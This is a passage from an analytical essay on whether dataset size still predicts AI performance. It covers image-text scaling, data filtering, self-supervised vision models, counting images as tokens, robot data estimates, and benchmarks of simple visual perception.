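The fitted learning curves also show diminishing returns. For each dataset, they give an estimate of the ImageNet error that the largest network would approach if it trained forever on the same images: 26.7% with one billion pairs, 24.5% with ten billion and 23.3% with one hundred billion. The first tenfold increase lowers this limiting error by 2.2 percentage points and the second by 1.2. If the gain halved again, a trillion pairs would lower it by another 0.6 points. That would require nearly a quarter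 as many images as the 4.4 trillion that Villalobos and colleagues estimated to exist in 2022.

The size of the network mattered far more than the number of pairs. With one hundred billion pairs, the smallest network had an ImageNet error of 39.0%. The largest, with roughly seven times as many parameters, had an error of 24.9%, about 14 percentage points lower. Going from one to ten billion pairs reduced the error by at most 4 points for any of the three networks, and going from ten to one hundred billion reduced it by at most 1.2.

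### Why rare subjects gain most

The extra images helped more on tests of cultural diversity, which use household objects, landmarks and places from many countries. Across the three networks, 16 of 18 results improved between ten and one hundred billion pairs (reported p = 0.002). The mid-sized network's accuracy at identifying where Dollar Street photographs were taken was 36.4% with one billion pairs and 35.9% with ten billion, then rose to 41.7% with one hundred billion.

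Rare subjects gain more because the network is at an earlier point on their learning curves. Languages provide a good illustration, since Wang and colleagues published the share of each language in the collection. English accounts for 35.4% of the pairs and Bengali for 0.113%. The table uses these shares to estimate the number of pairs in each language, and gives the mid-sized network's accuracy at finding the right caption for a photograph:

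| Collection | Bengali pairs | Accuracy in Bengali | English pairs | Accuracy in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1.1 million | 9.2% | 350 million | 45.9% |
| 10 billion | 11 million | 33.6% | 3.5 billion | 47.6% |
| 100 billion | 113 million | 36.3% | 35 billion | 48.3% |

All three networks saw about 113 million Bengali samples during training. With the smallest collection, the network saw the same 1.1 million pairs about a hundred times each. English had so many examples that even the smallest collection offered more variety than the network could use. Bengali, too, gained much less from the second tenfold increase than from the first. Even rarer languages probably have more to gain from larger collections. Maori, for example, makes up 0.001% of the largest collection, or about a million pairs out of one hundred billion.

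Enlarging the whole dataset is an inefficient way to add Bengali data. Wang and colleagues also tried showing the network seven rare languages more often, so that each made up 1% of training. For Telugu, whose natural share is 0.036%, this meant about 28 times as many samples. Results improved clearly in the rare languages and fell slightly in common ones.

The finding about cultural diversity is also narrow, because the largest gains were in guessing where a photograph was taken. The largest network improved by only 1.2 percentage points at naming the household objects in Dollar Street's photographs, and the mid-sized one got slightly worse. With one hundred billion pairs, the largest network still named objects correctly in 66% of photographs from the richest homes and 34% from the poorest, almost the same gap as with ten billion.

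### What filtering cost

Wang and colleagues measured the effect of filtering by training the mid-sized network on three collections of five billion English pairs. They drew one at random, selected another with CLIP, and selected the third with a classifier they had trained on unfiltered web data. The CLIP selection did best on the Western-centric tests, but both filtered collections did worse than the random sample on the tests of cultural diversity.

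All three collections were in English, so the loss can't come simply from discarding other languages. A more likely reason is that the filter can only recognise a good match between an image and its text if its training data covered the subject. CLIP was trained on 400 million pairs, in which a local festival or an unfamiliar cooking pot may have appeared a few times or never. It would give such pictures low scores even when their captions were right, and the filter would then remove pictures of the subjects for which the next network most needs examples.

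The measured success of filtering therefore depends partly on which benchmarks researchers use. The best DataComp filter kept images that resembled ImageNet, and most of the usual benchmarks share ImageNet's emphasis on common Western objects and animals. A forecaster who relies on those benchmarks will conclude that 1.4 billion selected image-text pairs are better than one hundred billion unselected ones. That conclusion is correct for those benchmarks but may not hold for photographs taken outside the West, such as in Dhaka.

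### Two image networks trained on selected data

Developers of recent image networks have mostly trained on a selected portion of the images available to them. In 2025, Siméoni and colleagues at Meta published DINOv3, which learned without labels from 1.69 billion images chosen from about 17 billion. In July 2026, Fu, Tan and colleagues reported in *Vision Pretraining for Dense Spatial Perception* that they had trained LingBot-Vision, a network from the robotics company Robbyant, on a smaller set of 161 million images chosen from about two billion.

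The researchers selected web images that resembled those in trusted collections, such as ImageNet and several collections of street and indoor scenes. They used an older network, DINOv2, to turn every image into a list of numbers, then retrieved web images with similar lists for each trusted image. This produced about 143 million images, to which they added some 17 million from existing collections.

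Both networks learn by self-distillation. A "student" network receives a partly hidden image and is trained to match the output that a "teacher", a slowly updated copy of the student, produces from the full image. In LingBot-Vision, the student also has to work out where the edges of objects run, and the program deliberately hides the patches that contain those edges.

| | DINOv3 | LingBot-Vision |
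|---|---|---|
| Raw pool | 17 billion | 2 billion |
| Images kept | 1.69 billion | 161 million |
| Samples seen | 4.6 billion | 1.5 billion |
| Parameters | 7 billion | 1.1 billion |
| ImageNet accuracy, training only a final layer | 87.9% | 86.3% |
| Error in estimating distances indoors | 0.309 m | 0.296 m |
| Error in estimating distances on roads | 2.35 m | 2.55 m |
| Outlining objects in everyday scenes (out of 100) | 55.9 | 53.5 |

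The number of samples seen is the number of training steps multiplied by the number of images per step. DINOv3 used ten times as many images and, by Epoch's formula, roughly twenty times as much compute. It is slightly better on three of these four tests and slightly worse at judging distances indoors.

Fu and colleagues attribute their result to the training task, and an experiment on ImageNet's 1.28 million photographs supports this. With the same images and nearly identical settings, the new task raised the share of pixels whose estimated distance was roughly right from 81.4% to 84.7%. But the selection of images may also have helped. The trusted collections included training pictures from the indoor distance test itself, so the program searched two billion web images for similar ones.

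### Video

Video offers far more images than photography, but successive frames are nearly the same. V-JEPA 2, which Assran and colleagues at Meta published in 2025, learned from about 22 million videos and images, including more than a million hours of footage. It was trained to predict a numerical description of hidden parts of a video. Its 2026 successor, V-JEPA 2.1, used roughly seven times as many items, most of them still images.

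In October 2026, Yao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Next-Frame Prediction*, compared both with VANE, a network that predicts a description of the next frame from the earlier ones. They collected about 145 million images and 24 million videos to match the number of items used for V-JEPA 2.1. They chose most of the additional material by its resemblance to public datasets, from a much larger pool whose size they don't give. All three networks have about a billion parameters:

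| Test | V-JEPA 2 | V-JEPA 2.1 | VANE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 84.6% | 83.7% | 87.5% |
| Something Something v2 (actions in short videos) | 75.5% | 75.3% | 75.9% |
| Predicting a cook's next action, five guesses | 39.7% | 38.4% | 45.5% |
| Outlining objects in still scenes (out of 100) | 24.4 | 47.8 | 51.0 |

With about seven times as many items, V-JEPA 2.1 did slightly worse than V-JEPA 2 on the first three tests and nearly twice as well on the fourth. It also used a revised training task, so that gain can't be attributed to the data alone. VANE then did better than V-JEPA 2.1 on all four tests with the same number of items.

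The number of samples seen is ambiguous for video, because a sample can be a clip or a frame. VANE's training schedule comes to about 1.2 billion images and 350 million video clips. The clips have 16 or 64 frames each, only a quarter of a second apart, so the network processed about 8.3 billion video frames.

VANE also benefited from images that its own count leaves out. It learns to predict descriptions from DINOv2, which had already trained on 142 million images selected from 1.2 billion. When Yao and colleagues trained a smaller version of VANE to predict raw pixels instead, its ImageNet accuracy was 75.8%, compared with 84.5% with DINOv2's descriptions. The same omission affects the count for any collection that another network has filtered. LingBot-Vision's 161 million images also depend on DINOv2, and the 1.4 billion pairs kept by DataComp's best filter depend on the 400 million pairs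 that CLIP trained on.

### Meta's industry-scale collection

Meta has also trained on a much larger collection than the one for DINOv3. In *Xray-Visual Models*, Mishra, Lin and colleagues (2026) started with more than 100 billion images and videos from Facebook and Instagram. They kept about 15 billion images with captions and 10 billion videos with hashtags, although elsewhere in the paper they give these figures as 10 billion and 5 billion.

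Their best image network reached 89.3% on ImageNet when they trained only a final layer. In the same comparison, Zhai and colleagues' 2021 network, trained on three billion images, scored 89.0% under a slightly different procedure. Five times as many images and five years of better methods had added 0.3 points. ImageNet had become too easy to show how much the networks had improved. On ObjectNet, where everyday objects appear in unusual positions, the newer network scored 83.8% and the older one 69.6%.

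Mishra and colleagues measured the effects of selection separately. Showing a small network fewer pictures of common subjects and more of rare ones raised its ImageNet accuracy from 65.4% to 72.7%. In another test, filtering by the similarity of image and caption, together with a change in training, added only 1.1 points. Accuracy also rose steadily as they increased the collection from one billion to five billion distinct examples while keeping the length of training fixed. This agrees with WebLI-100B, where most of the improvement on ImageNet came before ten billion examples.

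The collection helped most on Meta's own material. In a task that involved judging whether an advertisement matched an Instagram video, random guessing would score 50, a network of the same size trained on other data scored 56, and Meta's network scored 67. Part of this gain came from using a language model to read the captions. But Mishra and colleagues found that adding a cleaner public collection made results on such internal tasks worse, even though it slightly improved the ImageNet score. Billions more of its users' pictures may therefore be worth having for a company that wants to sort those pictures, long after public benchmark scores have stopped improving.

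More data also still helps with satellite images. *Scaling Remote Sensing Foundation Models* describes training on more than a quadrillion pixels, about a fifth as many as WebLI-100B has after resizing. The error kept falling as the number of full satellite scenes rose from 5,000 to a million (about four billion pictures of 512 by 512 pixels), with diminishing returns but no sign of reaching a minimum. Making the network about twenty times larger brought almost no benefit, the opposite of what happened with web photographs.

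### Which count still tracks performance

| System | Raw pool | Images kept | Samples seen | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DataComp, best filter | 12.8 billion | 1.4 billion | 12.8 billion | 79.2% (zero-shot) |
| WebLI-100B, largest network | 100 billion | 100 billion | 100 billion | 75.1% (zero-shot) |
| DINOv3 | 17 billion | 1.69 billion | 4.6 billion | 87.9% (final layer) |
| LingBot-Vision | 2 billion | 161 million | 1.5 billion | 86.3% (final layer) |
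| VANE | not given | 145 million, plus 24 million videos | 1.2 billion, plus 350 million clips | 87.5% (small added network) |
| Xray-Visual, image network | over 100 billion, with videos | 15 billion | – | 89.3% (final layer) |

The first two accuracies are lower partly because those networks weren't trained on labelled ImageNet photographs, so they can only be compared with each other. The DataComp network was more accurate than the WebLI-100B network, although it was smaller and trained on about a seventieth of the images and an eighth of the samples. Wang and colleagues attribute their lower score to their use of many languages, minimal filtering, and a shortcut that skipped half of each image to save compute. Among the networks in the last four rows, a hundredfold difference in images kept corresponds to a difference of three percentage points in accuracy.

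A larger raw pool matters mainly because it lets developers be more selective. LAION, DataComp's best filter, DINOv2, DINOv3 and LingBot-Vision all kept between 8% and 12% of their candidates. If that share holds, a forecaster can estimate the size of a selected collection from its raw pool, but that size is a poor guide to the accuracy of models trained on it.

The number of images kept still helps predict results up to a few billion images, provided the source and method stay the same. Beyond ten billion, it has almost stopped predicting results on the familiar benchmarks. The number of samples seen during training has remained a better predictor. In the WebLI-100B experiment, longer training improved results on every kind of task that Wang and colleagues plotted, even when images were repeated, and larger networks improved ImageNet accuracy much more than larger collections did. Training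 compute reflects both the length of training and the size of the network, so it is now the best single predictor of accuracy on common subjects. It is reliable only for comparing models trained with the same method, since LingBot-Vision came close to DINOv3 with about a twentieth of the compute.

For rare subjects, the useful figure is the number of distinct images of the subject. One hundred billion web images may include a million with Maori text, while a collection filtered for English may include none. Developers seldom publish these counts, so a forecaster usually can't tell from a dataset's total size which subjects a network will handle badly.

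## 2024 to 2026: what forecasters use now

Many leading AI models no longer have a separate image dataset. Their developers train one network on text, images and often video together, and count all of it in tokens. In an image, a token is usually a small square of pixels, the counterpart of a word fragment in text. Epoch AI lists image datasets and these mixed datasets in one column, with 400 million captioned images for OpenAI's CLIP in 2021 and 30 trillion tokens for Meta's Llama 4 in 2025. Because the units differ, the 75,000-fold difference between the two figures is a poor measure of how much training data has grown.

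### How many tokens an image is worth

A fair comparison requires converting CLIP's images into tokens. One version of CLIP divides a picture of 336 by 336 pixels into squares of 14 by 14, which gives 24 × 24 = 576 squares. Villalobos and colleagues assumed about 30, and an earlier estimate was as low as three. Even without the captions, the choice makes a large difference:

| Tokens per image | CLIP's images, in tokens | Size of Llama 4's dataset relative to CLIP's |
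|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.2 billion | 25,000 times |
| 30 | 12 billion | 2,500 times |
| 576 | 230 billion | 130 times |

The number of tokens also depends on resolution. *Youtu-VL* (2026), by a team at Tencent, describes a model that cuts a picture into 16-by-16-pixel squares and merges every four neighbouring squares into one token. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels becomes 49 tokens, and a 4K photograph at full size would become about 8,100. The larger picture has about 165 times as many tokens, which probably overstates how much more a network can learn from it.

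The same team started with about five trillion tokens of image-text pairs and reduced them to about one trillion, partly by balancing common and rare subjects. During this process, it used another model to rewrite short web captions as detailed descriptions, which adds tokens without adding images.

Developers still prefer tokens because each one takes about the same compute to process, so they can estimate training compute and cost from the token count and the size of the network. They can't do this from the number of images if the images vary in size and make up an unknown share of the data.

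### A learning curve for text and images together

In *VIVAS*, Kan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) fitted an error curve to a closely related four-billion-parameter model. The model was trained on about 10 trillion tokens of text and then on 2.4 trillion tokens of mixed text and images, so text made up at least four fifths of the total.

Most models of this kind take images as input but are trained only to predict text, so they can discard any visual detail that doesn't help them predict the next word. VIVAS is also trained to predict the image, which a separate program has converted into codes from a vocabulary of 150,000. In a trial on half a trillion tokens, predicting images in this way raised the scores on all twelve tests that Kan and colleagues report, by three points on average. Using codes based on pixels alone lowered all twelve scores, by 1.5 points on average. The number of training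 tokens was the same each time, so a forecaster who knew only that number would have missed both effects.

As with VANE, the count leaves out some of the images that contributed to the model, because the program that produces the codes relies on DINOv3 and another existing network.

The fitted curve relates the average error on 27 benchmarks to compute:

error ∝ compute^(−α)

The exponent α was about 0.102 for the first 1.8 trillion tokens of mixed training, and about 0.079 for the last 0.6 trillion, when training focused on particular tasks such as reading text in images and locating objects. Ten times as much compute therefore reduces the error by 21% with the first exponent and 17% with the second. Halving the error takes about 900 times as much compute with the first and 6,500 times with the second.

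This curve tracks a single model during training, as its average score rose from 43% to over 74%. Compute increased only because the model processed more tokens, so the curve can't predict what a larger model would achieve, or what more images would add if the amount of text stayed the same. A model partway through training may also score worse than one trained on a schedule designed to end at that point. The formula also has no error floor, although the exponent had already fallen once within the measured range.

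### What current forecasts extrapolate

Epoch's analysis of whether AI training can keep growing until 2030 treats data as one of several limits, which also include electric power and chip production. Images and video add to the supply of data. This kind of analysis depends more on an estimate of how many usable tokens exist than on how fast datasets have grown.

If the best dataset size grows with the square root of compute, a training run with a thousand times the compute of Llama 4's largest version would need roughly 32 times its 30 trillion tokens, or 950 trillion. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that all online video amounts to around a quadrillion tokens, so whether such a run has enough data could depend on including video. Under the same assumption, if an estimate of the data supply is off by a factor of two, the resulting estimate of how much compute developers can usefully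 apply is off by a factor of four.

The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts the development of advanced AI, bases its 2026 updates on the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete (measured by how long they take a skilled person), how much AI speeds up programming, and revenue. None of these requires a trend in dataset size. Hardware affects the forecasts indirectly, because revenue helps to pay for chips. A shortage of data would matter as a reason to expect one of the trends to slow.

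Epoch's Capabilities Index needs even less information about inputs. It combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, which forecasters can extrapolate directly.

One argument for forecasting from inputs is that their trends are steady. Moravec's 1988 forecast of processing speed held up reasonably well for about thirty years, far longer than any AI benchmark has remained useful. Companies also order chips and build data centres years in advance, so some future inputs are already known. Predicting abilities from those inputs is less reliable, and Moravec got this wrong for robots.

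Forecasters who measure ability directly don't have to infer it from the amount of training data. The trend in a score already includes past improvements in data, computing and methods, so extrapolating it assumes only that their combined effect will stay about the same. A forecaster who extrapolated ImageNet scores in 2011 would have badly underestimated AlexNet, but one who relied on the number of training images, which hadn't changed, would have expected no improvement.

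AlexNet also supports a more sceptical view, close to Steinhardt's, that changes of method make both kinds of extrapolation unreliable. This is a good reason to give a wide range of dates, but it is less helpful for choosing the middle of the range. Averaging over many benchmarks and several years also smooths out some of the jumps caused by changes of method. The objection is most serious when an ability depends on one scarce kind of data or one training technique, as it seems to in robotics and some simple visual tasks.

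### The robot data gap

Text and pictures were already on the web when AI developers needed them. A robot that learns to handle objects also needs recordings of the motor commands that go with each video, and few exist. Goldberg (2025), in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*, estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the training data of a large vision-language model. This is plausible, since someone reading 250 words a minute, day and night, would read 13 trillion words in that time. The largest comparable robot dataset held about one year of recordings, which many robots remotely controlled by people had collected in less than a year. At that rate, Goldberg wrote, a general-purpose robot would take 100,000 years.

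The arithmetic assumes that data collection doesn't speed up. If the amount collected doubled every year, the total would reach 100,000 years' worth in about 17 years, and if it grew tenfold every year, in about six. The arithmetic also assumes that a robot needs as many hours of experience as a language model needs of text, and nobody knows whether it does. The actual amount has already grown a little. *HumanNet* (2026) mentions a model trained on 20,000 hours of robot data, or 2.3 years.

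Goldberg doubts that simulation or video will close the gap soon. Simulation works well for robots that fly or walk, but handling objects involves friction and tiny deformations that programs model badly, and an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass. Ordinary video is flat, and computer vision can't yet recover finger movements from it precisely enough. (His figure of 35,000 years for all the video on YouTube is probably much too low. At 500 hours a minute, people upload that much in about 14 months.)

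He would rather combine learning with conventional engineering and use robots for narrow tasks, collecting data as they work. Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded, has gathered 22 years of data by sorting more than 100 million packages. That is many more hours than the one-year dataset contains, but it covers a much narrower range of tasks.

The roboticist Chris Paxton responded to an earlier talk by Goldberg with a more optimistic calculation, in *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?* He aimed for two trillion tokens, the size of the dataset for Llama 2, a language model from 2023. A robot that records ten useful tokens a second would need over 6,000 years. Paxton multiplied this by ten, because no robot does useful work all the time, and rounded it up to 70,000. He then assumed a fleet of 1,000 robots, and that simulation and human video would each reduce the remaining time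 tenfold:

70,000 years ÷ 1,000 ÷ 10 ÷ 10 = 0.7 years

Paxton thinks this would be a billion-dollar project. He also lists reasons for doubt, including that the benefits of simulation and video may overlap. Without simulation or video, the fleet would need 70 years. Matching Llama 4's 30 trillion tokens instead of Llama 2's total would multiply any of these times by 15. But he counts only one useful token per video frame, and a network typically uses hundreds. At a hundred per frame, the fleet would need less than a year, even without simulation or video.

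In a *HumanNet* experiment, a model trained on 1,000 hours of first-person human video did about as well as one trained on 100 hours of robot data, which suggests that an hour of video is worth roughly a tenth of an hour of robot data. Paxton's plan has ten years of video for every year of robot data. If the experiment's ratio holds, the video would only double the useful data, and the estimate of 0.7 years would rise to 3.5.

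The best evidence for video comes from *EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu and colleagues, 2026), which trained models on up to 20,854 hours of video from head-mounted cameras. A program estimated wrist and finger movements, and the model learned to predict them. *EgoScale* then trained each model further with a small number of robot demonstrations for tasks such as unscrewing a bottle cap and transferring liquid with a syringe. The average completion score rose from 0.30 with 1,000 hours of human video to 0.71 with 20,000. The estimates of hand movement were evidently good enough to help, though Goldberg was right that such estimates are imprecise.

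The prediction error fell in a nearly straight line against the logarithm of the hours:

error = 0.024 − 0.003 × ln(*D*)

Zheng and colleagues define *D* as the number of hours, but they presumably mean thousands of hours, because the formula would otherwise give an impossible negative error above about 3,000 hours. With *D* in thousands, the predicted error reaches zero at about three million hours, so the line must flatten before then. HumanNet's collection already has one million hours. Zheng and colleagues found no sign of diminishing returns beyond those built into any logarithmic trend, and they don't extrapolate beyond their measurements.

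Two other projects found similar trends, *Motus2* (2026) with video from paired cameras and *λ₀* (2026) with humanoid robots. How much data a robot needs also depends on how exact it has to be. *The Curse of Precision* (2026) fitted this relation to three tasks, including inserting a peg:

log(*N*) = *a* + *b* ÷ (*P* − *c*)

*N* is the amount of data, *P* is the permitted error, *c* is a limit that depends on the system, and *a* and *b* are constants. Suppose *a* is zero and 1,000 demonstrations are enough when the permitted error is two millimetres above *c*. At one millimetre above *c*, the robot would need a million. A forecast based on folding shirts could therefore be far too optimistic about tasks that require more precision, such as assembling watches.

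Roboticists disagree about how far data will take them. MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics* reports on a debate in May 2025, at which Russ Tedrake described robots that learned to core and slice apples. As their training data grew, they began to recover from mistakes in ways that engineers previously had to program. Aude Billard replied that real-world data is scarce and the variety of tasks is endless. Tedrake argued for data but still thought that solving robotics might take decades.

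Cheaper equipment has made robot data easier to collect. In *Maybe Data Really is All You Need*, Paxton writes that a mobile kit with four simple arms costs a bit over $30,000, about as much as a single research arm used to. Dataset trends are therefore still useful for forecasting progress in robotics, if forecasters count hours of robot data, human video and simulation separately.

### Simple visual tasks

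Frontier models still make mistakes on pictures that people find easy. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, November 2026) reports results for eight models on 2,876 questions, such as how many eggs three trays can hold. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did best, with 65.6%. It scored 83.4% at telling similar things apart but only 27.5% at counting, and no other model counted better.

The benchmark exaggerates the difference between models and people. Su and colleagues kept a question only if three people had all answered it correctly, so people score 100% by design. They also removed questions that were too easy for the models. However, the scoring method raises the models' scores, because an answer counted as correct if any one of three attempts was right. Astra's accuracy on a single attempt could be anywhere from 22% to 65.6%, depending on how consistent its answers were.

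*BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested people and models on the same 388 questions. Adults averaged 94.1%, and the best model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 49.7%. On tasks that involved following tangled lines from one end to the other, people scored 89.5% and Gemini 13.2%. These results date from January 2026, and developers have released stronger models since. *KidVis* (2026) also found a substantial gap between 20 models and children aged six and seven.

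Chen and colleagues report that Gemini 3 Pro scored 92.8% on MMMU, a test of college-level questions with pictures. Some of that score may come from knowledge rather than sight, since another study they cite found that models could reach 42.9% on the same test without seeing the pictures. A forecaster who used MMMU to predict how well a model can see would have been far too optimistic. A combined index can also overstate how well a model sees if most of its tests reward knowledge.

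It isn't clear that more images would solve the problem, and Su and colleagues point out that only a training experiment could show whether more data would raise a low score. The VIVAS results suggest that changing what a model has to predict can improve its perception without more data. Whatever the cause, models are getting better at these tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, scored 10.7% on HumanSightBench's counting questions, and Astra scored 27.5%. But two models are too few to estimate when a model will count as reliably as a person.
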